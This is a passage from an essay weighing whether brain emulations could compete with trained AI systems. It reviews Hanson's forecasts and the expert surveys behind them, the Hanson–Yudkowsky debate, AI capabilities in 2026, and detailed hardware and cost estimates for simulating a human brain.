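In a hypothetical case where *h* is $10, *k* is 1,000 and the program would do a billion hours of work, the emulation is cheaper only if finding the program costs more than about $10 billion. For a job with only a million hours of work, the threshold drops to about $10 million. (The formula leaves out the cost of scanning a brain, which would raise both thresholds.) Emulations are therefore most likely to remain competitive because of search costs in rare occupations. Hanson makes a similar point about ordinary software in *A Tangled Task Future*, where he notes that the fixed cost of writing a program and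 adapting the tasks around it is easiest to justify for frequent tasks.

His main claim, though, was that human-level software was centuries away by the usual methods and that emulation would probably arrive sooner.

### Two to four centuries

In *AI Progress Estimate*, Hanson guessed that research in his area of AI had covered 5 to 10 per cent of the distance to human ability in 20 years, with no sign of speeding up. Colleagues with similar experience roughly agreed. Hanson did AI research at Lockheed and NASA from 1985 to 1993, and he assessed the field's progress when he returned to present a conference paper in 2012. The demonstration that most impressed him there was a program that wrote sentences about short videos. Human judges rated 26.7 per cent of its sentences true, and found that 7.9 per cent described an event that mattered in the video.

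If a field covers a fraction *f* of the distance to human level in 20 years and continues at that pace, it will take another 20/*f* − 20 years to get there. That is 180 years for 10 per cent and 380 for 5 per cent. In *The Age of Em*, Hanson wrote that about half of AI's subfields would take two to four centuries to reach human level, and that building a machine with broad human abilities would probably take longer.

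He kept asking experienced researchers the same question until 2017. He asked about each field as people had understood it 20 years earlier, because a field redefined around its successes would seem to have progressed faster than it had. The table gives some of the answers from AI Impacts' *Hanson AI Expert Survey*, with the time remaining if progress continues at a constant pace.

| Year | Researcher | Field | Distance covered in 20 years | Years still needed |
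|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2012 | Melanie Mitchell | Reasoning by analogy | 5% | 380 |
| 2012 | Murray Shanahan | Representing knowledge | 10% | 180 |
| 2013 | Claire Cardie | Language | 20% | 80 |
| 2013 | Boi Faltings | Satisfying constraints | Already past human level | 0 |
| 2014 | Aaron Dollar | Robotic grasping | Under 1% | Over 1,980 |
| 2016 | Henry Kautz | Language | 10% | 180 |
| 2017 | Thore Husfeldt | Explanations people can follow | Under 0.5% | Over 3,980 |

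Robin Hanson still put human-level AI at least a century away in AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson* (September 2019). He said that each earlier AI boom had also produced demonstrations that amazed people, and he saw nothing unusual in the current ones. He trusted researchers with long, broad experience because they could list the simplifications that had made a success such as AlphaGo, the program that beat champions at the board game Go, easier than it looked. He thought that computers were already powerful enough to match an insect's brain, but that nobody could program a machine to do all the small, messy things an insect does.

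The survey was a weak basis for a forecast of several centuries. It had about 15 respondents, and a report published by Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy) gives "people Robin Hanson happened to ask" as an example of participants who weren't objectively selected. A larger survey of machine-learning researchers in 2016 asked almost the same question. AI Impacts' *Surveys on fractional progress towards HLAI* extrapolated both surveys' answers in the same way, counting from 2020. The median was 372 years for Hanson's respondents and 36 years for the 107 usable answers in the larger survey.

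Experience explains part of the gap. The eight people in the 2016 survey with at least 20 years in their field gave answers that implied 142 years, while those with less than ten years implied 24. Hanson could take this as support for trusting veterans, but if most progress was recent, a veteran's average includes many slow years that are a poor guide to the current pace. Two-thirds of the 2016 respondents thought their field was accelerating, as did four of the nine people in Hanson's survey who gave a view.

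Straight-line extrapolation works badly when inputs grow exponentially. If $1,000 grows by 10 per cent a year, it reaches $100,000, a tenth of the way to a million, after about 48 years. Extrapolating in a straight line from there gives another 435 years to reach a million, but it takes only 24. Computing power for AI research grew roughly a thousandfold in the 20 years before Hanson's first survey. If every further 5 per cent of the distance needed another thousandfold increase, 372 years of progress would need about 10⁵⁶ times as much computing. Training GPT-3, a language model from 2020, took about 3 × 10²³ operations, so the final system would need nearly 10⁸⁰. All the sunlight that has ever reached the Earth could supply enough energy to erase only about 10⁵⁵ bits at Landauer's limit, the minimum energy needed to erase a bit. Evolution produced human minds with far less computation,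 so the experts' percentages cannot have measured the distance in a way that supports the extrapolation.

The arithmetic also assumed that each AI subfield had to reach human level separately, through the work of its own researchers. AI Impacts' *Are AI surveys seeing the inside view?* suggested that researchers might instead expect a few fast-growing subfields to produce the full range of human skills. Something like that happened. Cardie's answer implied human-level language ability in about 2093 and Kautz's in about 2196, but by 2026 the trained systems that Belkin describes were already writing reports and translating.

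### Integrated brains and modular programs

Hanson also had a theory of why it should be hard to write software that equals the brain. In *How Does Brain Code Differ?*, he treats the structures in a human brain as code that evolution produced through a very long search, and compares them with the code that people write.

The comparison depends on two ways of keeping a complicated system manageable. Abstraction replaces many similar routines with a single general one. Modularity limits how much each part depends on the others, so a change in one place forces few changes elsewhere. A programmer who needs something new usually has plenty of memory, so it is easiest to write a separate module from scratch and connect it loosely to the rest. The result is modular but not very well organised. Each later adaptation makes it more fragile, which programmers call software rot, and eventually they throw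 it away and start again.

Evolution could not add new software as freely as programmers can, because it never separated software from hardware. More software meant more brain tissue, which uses a lot of energy and takes up space. A new ability had to come from a bigger brain, the loss of an old ability or a more compact way of organising what was already there. Hanson argues that over a very long time this pressure produced code that is unusually well integrated and abstract. That would explain why brains tolerate local damage, why nobody can cut out a small piece of one to do a small job, and why a single brain can learn so many different jobs. On this view, artificial software could match the brain only after a comparable effort to organise it, which human programmers rarely make because their code will soon rot anyway.

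The theory fits much of what programmers experience, but the evidence about brains is weak. Hanson sees little rot in the old brain systems that people use to learn. But lineages whose brains became too fragile to adapt would have died out, so we would see little rot among the survivors even if rot had been common.

Lemire (2015), a computer scientist replying to Hanson on software rot, disputed the contrast between brains and software. He argued that brains are modular too, since someone who loses the ability to read after losing neurons may be otherwise unimpaired. Brains also have layers, as software does. A football player can think about strategy without attending to how to throw the ball, just as a music program leaves control of the sound chip to other software. And programmers have learned to make software improve with age, using automated tests and records of every change. In Lemire's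 view, some of what looks like rot is a matter of taste, because programmers, especially young ones, often prefer to start from scratch.

In *sciam blog article*, a March 2016 exchange on a futurist mailing list, Smigrodzki (2016) argued that only the lower parts of the brain are tangled and wired in detail by the genes. He thought the cortex was highly modular and most likely ran a fairly uniform algorithm throughout, which also controlled how it rewired itself. Hanson accepted that some parts might be simple but held that the whole system was not.

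In June, in another exchange with Smigrodzki, Hanson compared brains to dozens of old, badly organised financial programs supplied only as object code, the machine instructions without the programmers' readable version. Anyone could run the programs, but it would be very hard to work out from them how to write one general financial system. He thought the same was true of brains, as he explained in *Critical take on The Age of Em* (2016). This is consistent with the case of the 6502's BASIC, which programmers could translate without learning how it worked.

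*The Brain as a Universal Learning Machine* frames the same disagreement as a question of how much of the mind's detail comes from the genes and how much from learning during life. If the genes specify most of it, engineers have to reproduce the results of evolution's long search. If most of it is learned, they only need a good general learning method and enough experience for it to learn from, and the detail would form without anyone having to write or understand it.

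### Is copying only easier to picture?

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI theorist who debated Hanson publicly from 2008, thought the case for emulation rested on confusing ignorance with difficulty. We can picture scientists copying a brain cell by cell because each step looks like an improved version of something they already do, but we cannot picture an insight that nobody has had yet. This difference reflects what people know now and is little guide to which discovery will come first. In 1880, a mechanical bird might likewise have been easier to imagine than a fixed-wing aircraft.

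Yudkowsky challenged Hanson to name a case in which people first reproduced a useful natural effect by copying biology at a low level, without understanding the principles behind it. One example would not have surprised him, but he doubted that anyone could find three, or a single major one. He argued that engineers had usually understood an effect before they reproduced it, so anyone who expected intelligence to be an exception needed a sign that would have identified real exceptions in advance. A sense that intelligence was mysterious could not be that sign, because people had felt the same about life and flight.

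Yudkowsky argued only that AI would not come first by emulation, not that it would come soon. So far he has been right about that, but his reason has held up less well. AI researchers produced systems that reason and write without first understanding intelligence, and while knowing little about how those systems do it. This is close to what Hanson had hoped emulation would allow.

### Training finds programs that nobody wrote

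Training replaces the programmer with an automatic search. Engineers write a fairly short program that defines a neural network, a large set of simple arithmetic units joined by adjustable numbers called weights. At first the weights are random and the network's output is nonsense. For a language model, the training program shows the network a passage of text and has it assign a probability *p* to each word or piece of a word that might come next. The penalty, or loss, is

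*L* = −log *p*(the actual next word)

It is zero if the network was certain and right, and it grows as the network gives the true word a lower probability. The program then calculates how a tiny change in each weight would affect the loss and moves all the weights a little in the direction that lowers it:

*θ* ← *θ* − *η*∇*L*(*θ*)

Here *θ* stands for all the weights, ∇*L* for the direction in which the loss rises fastest, and *η* for the size of the step. Computers repeat this step over trillions of words. A network can predict the next word of a contract, a proof or a program much more easily if it has some working equivalent of law, logic or programming, so training tends to produce such equivalents. Later, developers have the model attempt tasks, and they adjust the weights to favour whatever led to good results.

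Training gets round the programming problem much as emulation would have done, because nobody needs to know how the finished system works. It is also a far more directed search than evolution. An animal's genes survive or die together, so its death gives little information about which of them were at fault, while a single training step computes a separate correction for each of billions of weights. Training on text also starts from material that human brains have already organised. As Belkin points out, developers can capture human skills this way without simulating anybody. He adds that someone looking ahead from 2000 had good reason to expect otherwise, since engineered intelligence seemed to need several conceptual breakthroughs, while brain mapping could plausibly progress from worms to people, though it would take a long time.

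Neither Hanson nor Yudkowsky foresaw how well this would work. The 2023 review *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM* compared predictions from their debate with later events. Hanson had seen promise in Cyc, a project whose staff entered facts about the world into a database by hand as logical statements. He expected programs to be able to use Cyc well before they could use ordinary human writing, and he dismissed as fantasy the idea of reaching human-level intelligence by feeding raw data into the right architecture. Yudkowsky correctly gave Cyc almost no chance. But he expected a few deep insights to bring the decisive progress, and thought someone who had them could probably run a mind about as capable as a person's on a 2008 desktop computer.

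Progress instead came largely from running old methods on far more hardware. People usually date the deep-learning boom from AlexNet, a 2012 image-recognition network. It mattered mainly because its makers ran it on graphics chips, which let them train a much larger network in about a week. Between 2012 and 2020, the computing power used in machine-learning projects doubled every six months. The review credits Hanson with a better view of this trend, and with expecting accumulated human knowledge to matter. In Google's 2023 paper on its PaLM 2 model, for instance, the section on data had 18 authors, more than the section on architecture. Hanson was therefore right about several ingredients of human-like software, though he thought the software itself was very far off.

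Trained networks also weaken the contrast between brain code and artificial code. Hanson's essay mentions code derived from statistical analysis of large datasets, but only as a small part of artificial software. A large language model has dense connections, does many small calculations in parallel at each step and stores learned information in the same weights that do the processing. Nobody can easily extract what it has learned about law and sell that separately. Hanson used these features to distinguish brains from programs, so any advantage that comes from integration is no longer unique to brains.

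In August 2017, Hanson asked his Twitter followers whether brain-like or familiar artificial software would win if both ran on the same hardware. In *Can Human-Like Software Win?*, he reports that only a quarter expected the brain-like kind to lose badly. Those who expected it to lose were mostly counting on new categories of software that did not yet exist. He thought this was a vague belief in change rather than a reason, and pointed out that any new category would start with less investment. These followers had a point, even if they could not have named the category, because large trained models are different enough from hand-written programs to count as a new one, and investors closed the investment gap within a few years.

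### What trained systems can do in late 2026

Mathematics gives the clearest evidence because a computer can check whether a proof is valid. On 18 October 2026, OpenAI's models found a proof of the local smoothing conjecture, a 1991 problem about how sharply waves can focus. OpenAI published the proof with a computer-checked version, according to its *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* (October 2026). In early November, a research system built by the startup Physical Superintelligence proved the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture, which limits how much faster quantum computers can be on most random inputs. The system found the proof on the third day of a run, according to The Quantum Insider's *AI-Assisted Proof Settles Longstanding Question About Quantum Speedups* (November 2026).

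The best models also do work that employers pay for. They often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. Anthropic, which makes Claude, reported in a securities filing that Claude wrote more than 90% of its code in September (Infobae, *Claude wrote more than 90% of Anthropic's code in September*, October 2026). The company's engineers increasingly direct and review the work instead of writing each line.

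*TheoPhysEval* (Chandra and colleagues, October 2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on 50 unpublished calculations in theoretical physics. The model got the right final answer to 49, at an average cost of under $3 each. A typical problem would take a world expert about a day or less. If we count that as eight hours, an emulated expert would have to run for less than about 38 cents an hour to compete on price.

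Opinion among programmers has also changed quickly. 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* (2026) reports that Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher and programmer, dismissed AI agents in October 2025 and thought making them work would take another decade. Two months later, after trying newer ones, he wrote that he had "never felt this much behind as a programmer". His reversal is another reason to be wary of forecasts based on experienced people's sense of how much work remains, whether they predict fast or slow progress.

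### What people still do better

Much paid work lacks the definite answers that proofs and physics problems have. Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, tested six recent models on tasks from its own work in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (November 2026). It graded the results by hand against the standard it expects of its employees, and no model met that standard on any task. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82 per cent and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra 65 per cent, although the two are roughly level on Epoch's index of standard benchmarks. In research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and had trouble identifying the most important findings. They also favoured their own output over better work by people.

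These tasks come from one organisation, and two Claude models reached a contractor's level in analysing a data centre. But the failures are informative because they involve judging what is worth doing and whether the result is good enough, which tests with fixed answers hardly measure. Wiblin, who hosts the 80,000 Hours podcast, likewise finds the evidence of faster progress in 2026 impressive but less decisive than it first looks, and lists complex real-world tasks among the remaining gaps.

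People also learn from much less data. Someone who hears and reads 30,000 words a day encounters about 220 million by the age of 20. Meta trained its 2024 Llama 3 models on over 15 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words), roughly 50,000 times as much text. Leading companies rarely publish such figures for their newest models. The comparison somewhat overstates the gap, because a person also learns by seeing and touching, starts with a brain shaped by evolution, and does not learn every major language and programming system. A model can also pick up a new task from a few examples in its instructions, though this alone does not change its weights.

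Games show when it matters that a program needs a lot of experience to learn. In 2017, AlphaGo Zero reached a superhuman level at Go in three days without studying any human games, while people had needed centuries to develop their knowledge of the game. It played about 4.9 million games against itself. A person who played ten a day for 50 years would finish fewer than 200,000. The extra games were easy to generate and score because the rules of Go fit in a small program and every game has a clear winner. For the video game StarCraft II, in which players see only part of the map, Google DeepMind had to first train its system on records of human play, according to *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*.

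Training a model is a fixed cost that the developer spreads over every copy, just as Hanson expected emulations to spread the cost of learning law. Needing 50,000 times as much text is therefore no handicap where the text exists. It is a handicap where experience is scarce, simulation is poor and results take years to appear. Nobody has a trillion words on how to turn round one particular failing hospital, or can run the attempt a million times, whereas a good manager learns something useful from doing it once.

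An emulation that reproduced the brain's plasticity would learn in the same way, and this is probably the best remaining reason to think it could do something that purpose-built AI cannot. But AI developers can gather experience from many copies of a model at work and train the next version on all of it, which no individual manager can do. They may also find a better learning method. The human brain proves that learning from little data is possible, but not that it requires copying a person.

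### What remains of the argument

Hanson still takes emulations seriously. In *AI risk, again* (2023), written a few months after ChatGPT appeared, he expected that AI would probably transform the economy sometime in the next few centuries, perhaps as emulations and perhaps in more alien forms. In *Is AGI Far?* (2024), an episode of the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, he compared emulations with language models and returned to software rot. The episode also covered the prospect of full human-level AI within 60 to 90 years, and whether chess and routine benchmarks are a poor guide to AI's effect on the economy. In 2026, Hanson presented the scenario of *The Age of Em* at a Foresight Institute event in Puerto Rico.

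His doubt about benchmarks is fair, and Epoch's results give it some support. In *How Does Brain Code Differ?* he measured software by what it earns, and observed that human brains still received the vast majority of wages. By that standard, a model that proves theorems but cannot decide which of its findings matter is still some way from replacing a research department. He also predicted that code written by other code would be less well organised than code written by people, and would rot faster. He was thinking of simple generators, such as compilers, whose output programmers replace instead of editing. Whether the prediction holds for code from large trained models should become clear as companies try to maintain it.

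The original argument needed human-level thought to be so hard to produce by other means that emulation would get there first and then have the market to itself for a long time. A list of weaknesses does not establish that. Systems that nobody programmed in the traditional sense now write most of one leading company's code and answer questions that mathematicians had failed to answer for decades. It is no longer reasonable to claim that engineers must copy a brain to build a mind that can do demanding intellectual work.

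Some human skills may still stay out of AI's reach for a while, probably those that involve judgement without quick feedback or learning from a handful of cases. While AI lacks such a skill, its price stays near a human wage, and an emulation that had the skill could earn that wage. But this would give emulations work only if AI still lacked the skill when they arrived, and developers now have strong reason to supply it. In the search-cost formula, *M* for a general skill such as sound judgement covers hours of work in nearly every profession, so even a search costing hundreds of billions of dollars could pay for itself.

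## What would an hour of emulated thinking cost?

The price of an emulated hour is the rent on the hardware for as long as that hour takes to compute. If an emulation occupies *n* chips, each chip rents for *r* dollars an hour, and the emulation runs at *s* times human speed, an hour of its thinking costs

*h* = *n* × *r* / *s*

A thousand chips at $2 an hour each, running a brain at half speed, would produce an hour of thought for $4,000. The hourly price per chip, *r*, is easy to look up, but the number of chips, *n*, and the speed, *s*, are harder to estimate because they depend on how detailed the brain model has to be.

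### The price of each level of detail

Sandberg and Bostrom estimated the computing power needed for most of their levels of emulation by multiplying the number of things a model tracks by the operations needed to update each one and the number of updates per second. For memory, they multiplied the number of things by the bytes needed to describe each one. They then extrapolated hardware trends to estimate when a $1 million machine would be fast enough to run the model in real time.

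| What the model tracks | FLOP/s | Memory | Year for a $1 million machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average activity of cell populations | 10¹⁵ | 50 terabytes | 2008 to 2023 |
| Neurons and their spikes | 10¹⁸ | 8 petabytes | 2019 to 2042 |
| Electrical state of each part of the cell | 10²² | 10 petabytes | 2033 to 2068 |
| Metabolic chemistry as well | 10²⁵ | 1 exabyte | 2044 to 2087 |
| Proteins | 10²⁶ | 10 exabytes | 2048 to 2093 |
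| States of protein complexes | 10²⁷ | 100 exabytes | 2052 to 2100 |
| Locations of protein complexes | 10³⁰ | 1,000 exabytes | 2063 to 2119 |
| Single molecules | 10⁴³ | 310 million exabytes | 2111 to 2201 |

The earlier date in each pair follows the trend for supercomputers, whose computing power per dollar was growing tenfold every four years or slightly less. The later date follows the trend for ordinary computers, which took 6.4 years to achieve the same growth. A $1 million machine that runs for three years costs about $38 an hour, before electricity, so the dates are also rough forecasts of when an emulation could compete with a professional's wage.

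The 2019 date for spiking neurons was far too early. Zanichelli and colleagues give $600 million as a typical price for a leading supercomputer, and El Capitan, one of the fastest, reaches about 1.7 × 10¹⁸ FLOP/s. At that price, 10¹⁸ FLOP/s still cost several hundred times the forecast in 2024. The table is also rough. For spiking neurons, the roadmap lists 10¹⁵ connections, ten operations for each and a thousand updates per second, which multiply to 10¹⁹, ten times the 10¹⁸ it gives. Sandberg and Bostrom call their figures order-of-magnitude estimates and "quite debatable".

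Zanichelli and colleagues still regard the hardware requirements as radically uncertain, and they work out two reference cases instead of a single answer. In the simpler case, each neuron has one changing quantity, its voltage *u*, which leaks back towards a resting value *u*₀ while incoming current *I* pushes it up:

*τ* d*u*/d*t* = −(*u* − *u*₀) + *R* × *I*

Here *τ* sets how fast the voltage leaks and *R* sets how strongly the current changes it. When *u* crosses a threshold, the model records a spike and resets the voltage. Simulating such a neuron can take as few as 4 to 40 operations per millisecond. Each spike that reaches a synapse, the junction between two neurons, adds a pulse of current with a fixed shape.

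The detailed case divides every neuron into five compartments and follows the opening and closing of the channels through which sodium and potassium cross the cell membrane. Its synapses also tire, because each has a stock of resources that runs down with use and then recovers. The program updates everything 10,000 times a second. At each step a neuron takes about 345 operations and a synapse about 8, so a human brain with 86 billion neurons and 170 trillion synapses needs

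(8.6 × 10¹⁰ × 345 + 1.7 × 10¹⁴ × 8) × 10⁴ ≈ 1.4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP/s

The synapses account for 98 per cent of this. Even the detailed case leaves out long-term plasticity, the chemicals that adjust whole brain regions at once, and the brain's non-neuronal cells. Zanichelli and colleagues warn that highly detailed models could need hundreds of compartments per neuron, which would raise the cost of simulating the neurons in proportion.

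### From operations to chips

The 2026 essay that put the rent of an emulation at about $40,000 an hour starts from this total. It measures computing capacity in H100s, Nvidia AI chips that analysts often use as a unit. The ideas are the author's own, but the author discloses having worked with Anthropic's Claude, which wrote most of the appendices, where the detailed arithmetic appears. Readers can check the arithmetic by hand, and some steps need adjusting.

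An H100 has special circuits for the large blocks of multiplications that make up most of an AI model's work, and these can run at about 10¹⁵ FLOP/s. At that rate, 14,000 chips would be enough for the emulation. But a brain's activity is too sparse and irregular for those circuits, and the rest of the chip runs at about 6.7 × 10¹³ FLOP/s, so the emulation would need about 209,000 chips.

Even that figure is too low for a program that updates every synapse at every step. Each synapse takes about 16 bytes to describe, and reading all of them 10,000 times a second means moving 27 million terabytes every second. One H100 reads about 3 terabytes a second from its memory, so the job would need 9 million chips, or 900,000 if a better arrangement of the data avoided 90% of the reads.

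Nearly all of those reads achieve nothing. Cortical neurons fire between one and five times a second on average, so in more than 99.9 per cent of steps a synapse has no spike to pass on. Its state just drifts back towards rest, and the program can calculate the drift over any interval Δ in one go when the next spike arrives:

*x*(*t* + Δ) = *x*(*t*) × e^(−Δ/*τ*)

Programmers call this approach event-driven. Handling one spike at one synapse takes about 100 operations, compared with 80,000 a second for constant updating, so at one spike per second the synapses need 800 times less arithmetic. But the neurons' own equations still have to run at every time step, which limits the saving for the whole brain to a factor of about 44. After allowing for the overhead of passing spikes between chips, the essay assumes a factor of about 25.

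Long-term plasticity roughly doubles both the arithmetic and the memory. The essay also assumes less precise numbers, which let each chip work twice as fast, and concludes that about 5,000 chips could do the arithmetic. But it seems to count the gain from lower precision twice, so the figure should be nearer 9,000. This doesn't change the price, because by this point memory determines how many chips the emulation needs.

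The computer must hold every synapse in memory, whether or not it is active. The essay puts the total at 3 to 5 petabytes, and an H100 has 80 gigabytes of fast memory, so the emulation needs 37,500 to 62,500 chips. Yet the essay gives a range of 10,000 to 40,000 chips, with a central figure of 20,000, and only the top of that range can hold a whole brain. The central figure depends on deleting enough weak synapses to fit the rest into about 2 petabytes, though even that would fill 25,000 chips. The lowest figure depends on reducing the total to 1 petabyte. Nobody has shown that a detailed brain model still works after such pruning. Without pruning, renting the chips at $2 an hour each would cost $75,000 to $125,000 an hour.

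| What sets the number of chips | H100s |
|---|---|
| Arithmetic, at the chip's speed for AI | 14,000 |
| Arithmetic, at the speed a brain model can use | 209,000 |
| Reading every synapse at every step | 900,000 to 9 million |
| Arithmetic, event-driven and with plasticity | about 9,000 |
| Memory for every synapse | 37,500 to 62,500 |
| Memory after pruning to 1 or 2 petabytes | 12,500 to 25,000 |

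Simulating a body and its surroundings would add very little to the cost. Sandberg and Bostrom thought a convincing world for all the senses would take several hundred trillion FLOP/s, which about ten H100s could supply.

Working simulators support the higher memory figures. In *Scalable Construction of Spiking Neural Networks using up to thousands of GPUs*, Golosio, Tiddia and colleagues (2025) fitted 2.53 billion synapses onto each 64-gigabyte graphics chip, or 25 bytes per synapse. At that density, 170 trillion synapses would need about 54,000 H100s, although the team left some room for routing tables that grow with the size of the machine.

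*CerebroSim* (Feng, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) simulated 86 billion simple neurons and 100 trillion synapses on LineShine, a supercomputer in Shenzhen. The model needs at least 4,608 of LineShine's nodes, which together have about 2.7 petabytes of memory, as much as 33,000 H100s. Only a ninth of this is the fast memory that AI chips use, and the rest is ordinary, slower memory. So an emulation does not have to keep everything in fast memory, and a machine designed for emulation might cost less than a rented AI cluster.

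The team's largest memory saving would not help an emulation. The program can regenerate each synapse from a random seed whenever the neuron before it fires, instead of storing it, which cuts memory use to about a fifth of what a standard layout needs. This works because the model's wiring is random and never changes. A particular person's synapses would come from a scan and would change as the person learned, so the computer would have to store them.

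### Why not faster than five times human speed?

Each chip simulates some of the neurons and exchanges spikes with the other chips as the simulation runs. Each step covers 0.1 milliseconds of brain activity, so an emulation running at human speed has 100 microseconds to finish a step, and one running *s* times as fast has 100/*s* microseconds.

With 20,000 chips, each chip handles 4.3 million neurons, whose equations take about 11 microseconds per step. At five times human speed, each step can last 20 microseconds, which leaves 9 for synapses and messages. At ten times, a step can last only 10 microseconds, less than the neurons alone require. The essay's estimate is therefore that emulations would run at between one and five times human speed. The cheapest version, with only 10,000 chips, could not reach five times human speed because its neurons would take 23 microseconds per step.

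Adding chips would increase the speed for a while, because each chip would have fewer neurons to simulate, but the rent would rise too. Communication sets a harder limit. At a hundred times human speed, a step lasts one microsecond, about as long as a message takes to cross a single link in LineShine's network. Feng and colleagues partly avoid this problem by using the brain's own delays. A signal in their model takes 76 steps on average to reach its target, so the program can send most spikes well before they are due. But some signals have a delay of only one step, and the network has to deliver those immediately. Hanson's typical emulation runs at a thousand times human speed, which would leave a tenth of a microsecond per step and require hardware very different from a cluster of today's chips.

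### What supercomputers have managed

The largest simulations with published speeds run much more slowly than a brain.

| Simulation | Neurons | Synapses | Hardware | Time to compute one second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digital Brain, 2024 | 86 billion, simple | 47.8 trillion | 14,012 graphics chips | about 120 seconds |
| Macaque visual cortex, 2025 | 4.1 million, simple | 24.2 billion | 32 graphics chips | about 15 seconds |
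| Mouse cortex, 2025 | over 9 million, detailed | 26 billion | 145,728 Fugaku nodes | up to 32 seconds |
| CerebroSim, 2026 | 86 billion, simple | 100 trillion | 18,432 LineShine nodes | not stated |

At $2 per chip-hour, an hour of Digital Brain activity would cost about $3.4 million. The model is also much simpler than an emulation would have to be. According to Golosio and colleagues, who ran the macaque model, the Digital Brain did not store information about individual synapses. Their own largest run simulated 230 million neurons and 2.59 trillion synapses on 1,024 graphics chips. They expect their method to reach 20 billion neurons and 100 trillion synapses, about the scale of the human cortex, on JUPITER, a European supercomputer. Futurism reports that a team led by Markus Diesmann at the Jülich research centre in Germany plans to use JUPITER for a simulation at the scale of the whole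 human brain.

The mouse model gives an idea of how much computing time greater detail requires. The Allen Institute and Japanese researchers built it on Fugaku, Japan's flagship supercomputer (University of Electro-Communications, *One of World's Most Detailed Virtual Brain Simulations*, 2025). Each neuron has hundreds of compartments, and GeekWire reports that the full run took no more than 32 seconds per simulated second.

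Feng and colleagues cite an estimated computing rate of 7.3 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s for this simulation. Each second of brain activity took 32 seconds to simulate, or about 26 billion operations per neuron. At the same rate per neuron, the 16 billion neurons of the human cortex would need about 4 × 10²⁰ FLOP/s, 30 times as much as the detailed reference case for the entire brain. That would take more than six million H100s running at full speed, which would rent for over $12 million an hour.

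Real simulations run far below a computer's peak speed. The LineShine nodes that ran CerebroSim have a theoretical peak of 2.2 × 10¹⁸ FLOP/s, and the program sustained about 1 per cent of that. The mouse simulation used under 2 per cent of Fugaku's rated speed. Much of the shortfall comes from moving data. For example, the average message in CerebroSim is 357 bytes, while network links usually work best with packets of 4,000 to 8,000 bytes.

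The essay's figure of 11 microseconds assumes that the chip computes the neurons' equations at its full rated speed. At 1 or 2 per cent of that speed, each step would take roughly 600 to 1,100 microseconds. The emulation would think 6 to 11 times more slowly than a person, and an hour of its thought would cost about $240,000 to $440,000 on 20,000 chips. Better software would probably speed this up, but the essay's projection of one to five times human speed is well beyond anything in the table.

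None of these simulations reproduces a particular individual's brain. CerebroSim takes the rough pattern of connections between regions from brain scans and fills in the individual synapses at random. *State of Brain Emulation 2025* (2025) identifies experimental data, rather than hardware or algorithms, as the main barrier to better models. Fitting a model to such data also takes computing power, but Zanichelli and colleagues found no reliable basis for estimating how much. The hourly prices here cover only running a finished emulation.

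### Closing the gap with wages

At $40,000 an hour for the machine and one to five times human speed, an hour of emulated thought costs $8,000 to $40,000, or 40 to 200 times the essay's $200 rate for a senior professional. Halving the cost eight times would bring $40,000 down to about $156, below that rate. An emulation that kept all its synapses would need one or two more halvings.

Sandberg and Bostrom found that memory per dollar was growing tenfold every 4.8 years, which halves the price about every 17 months. At that rate, eight halvings would take 12 years. Memory in the largest machines has grown more slowly. According to Zanichelli and colleagues, El Capitan has over 42,000 times the processing power of the Earth Simulator of 2004 but only 540 times the memory. Memory therefore doubled about every 2.2 years, and if prices fell at the same rate, eight halvings would take about 18 years.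 Ordinary progress in hardware could therefore make emulations as cheap as today's professionals within a couple of decades, if the builders had everything else they needed.

### Competing with AI for the same chips

The gap with AI is much larger. A 2,000-word memo is about 3,000 tokens, the pieces of words that AI companies charge for. At the essay's price of $10 to $30 per million tokens for a leading model, writing the memo costs 3 to 9 cents. An emulated person might need several hours to write it, at $40,000 an hour. That is around a million times as much, so the cost of emulation would have to halve about twenty times to match the AI's.

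A factor of a million is probably too high, because the memo's price leaves out the text the model reads and any reasoning it writes before answering. The comparison also assumes the two memos are equally good. The physics problems in *TheoPhysEval*, at under $3 each, provide a better test because they have definite answers. If an emulated expert running at human speed spent eight hours on one problem, it would cost $320,000. That is still about 100,000 times as much, so the cost of emulation would have to halve about seventeen times to reach $3 per problem.

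Cheaper chips would close the gap between emulation and human professionals, whose fees do not depend on chip prices, but not the gap between emulation and AI, because both would get cheaper in the same proportion. After eight halvings of chip prices, the emulated physicist would charge $1,250 per problem and the AI about one cent. To close that gap, an emulation would have to use fewer chips for each hour of thought, or AI would have to use more. Emulations may be able to use fewer, since Carlsmith's central estimate of the computing needed to do the brain's work is only 10¹⁵ FLOP/s.

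Hardware trends may widen the gap. Zanichelli and colleagues report that every two years, peak processing speed has tripled, while memory bandwidth has grown 1.6-fold and the bandwidth between chips 1.4-fold. An emulation depends heavily on memory and communication, which improve more slowly. AI models also have to wait for data, but unlike an emulation, they can use the special circuits that account for much of a modern AI chip's speed.

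The rent of $2 per chip-hour also depends on what the chips could earn doing other work. The 20,000 H100s that run one emulated person could instead run 1,250 to 2,500 copies of a leading AI model, at 8 to 16 chips each. If that work brought in $10 per chip-hour, for instance, no owner would rent to an emulation for $2, and the price of an emulated hour at human speed would rise to $200,000.

The supply of chips also limits how many emulations could work at once. The essay uses a forecast of about 40 million H100-equivalents worldwide by the end of 2026. If all of them ran emulations instead of AI, they would support about 2,000 emulations at once.

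## Could emulations be made much cheaper and remain emulations?

Cheaper chips cannot close the gap between an emulation at $40,000 an hour and AI, because they lower the cost of both. To close it, the emulation would have to use far less hardware for each hour of thought. Builders could simplify its neurons, drop synapses or whole brain regions, run it on chips designed for simulating neurons, or train an ordinary neural network to imitate it. Most of these shortcuts change the model, so at some point the result is no longer a copy of the person.

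### Simpler neurons and smaller synapses

The detailed model behind that price uses about 3,450 operations per millisecond for each neuron, compared with 4 to 40 for the simplest spiking neuron. The Izhikevich model, which Zanichelli and colleagues also describe, adds a second variable to reproduce bursts of spikes and takes 10 to 40 operations if run coarsely. Replacing the detailed neurons with the simplest kind would cut the neurons' arithmetic by a factor of roughly 90 to 900.

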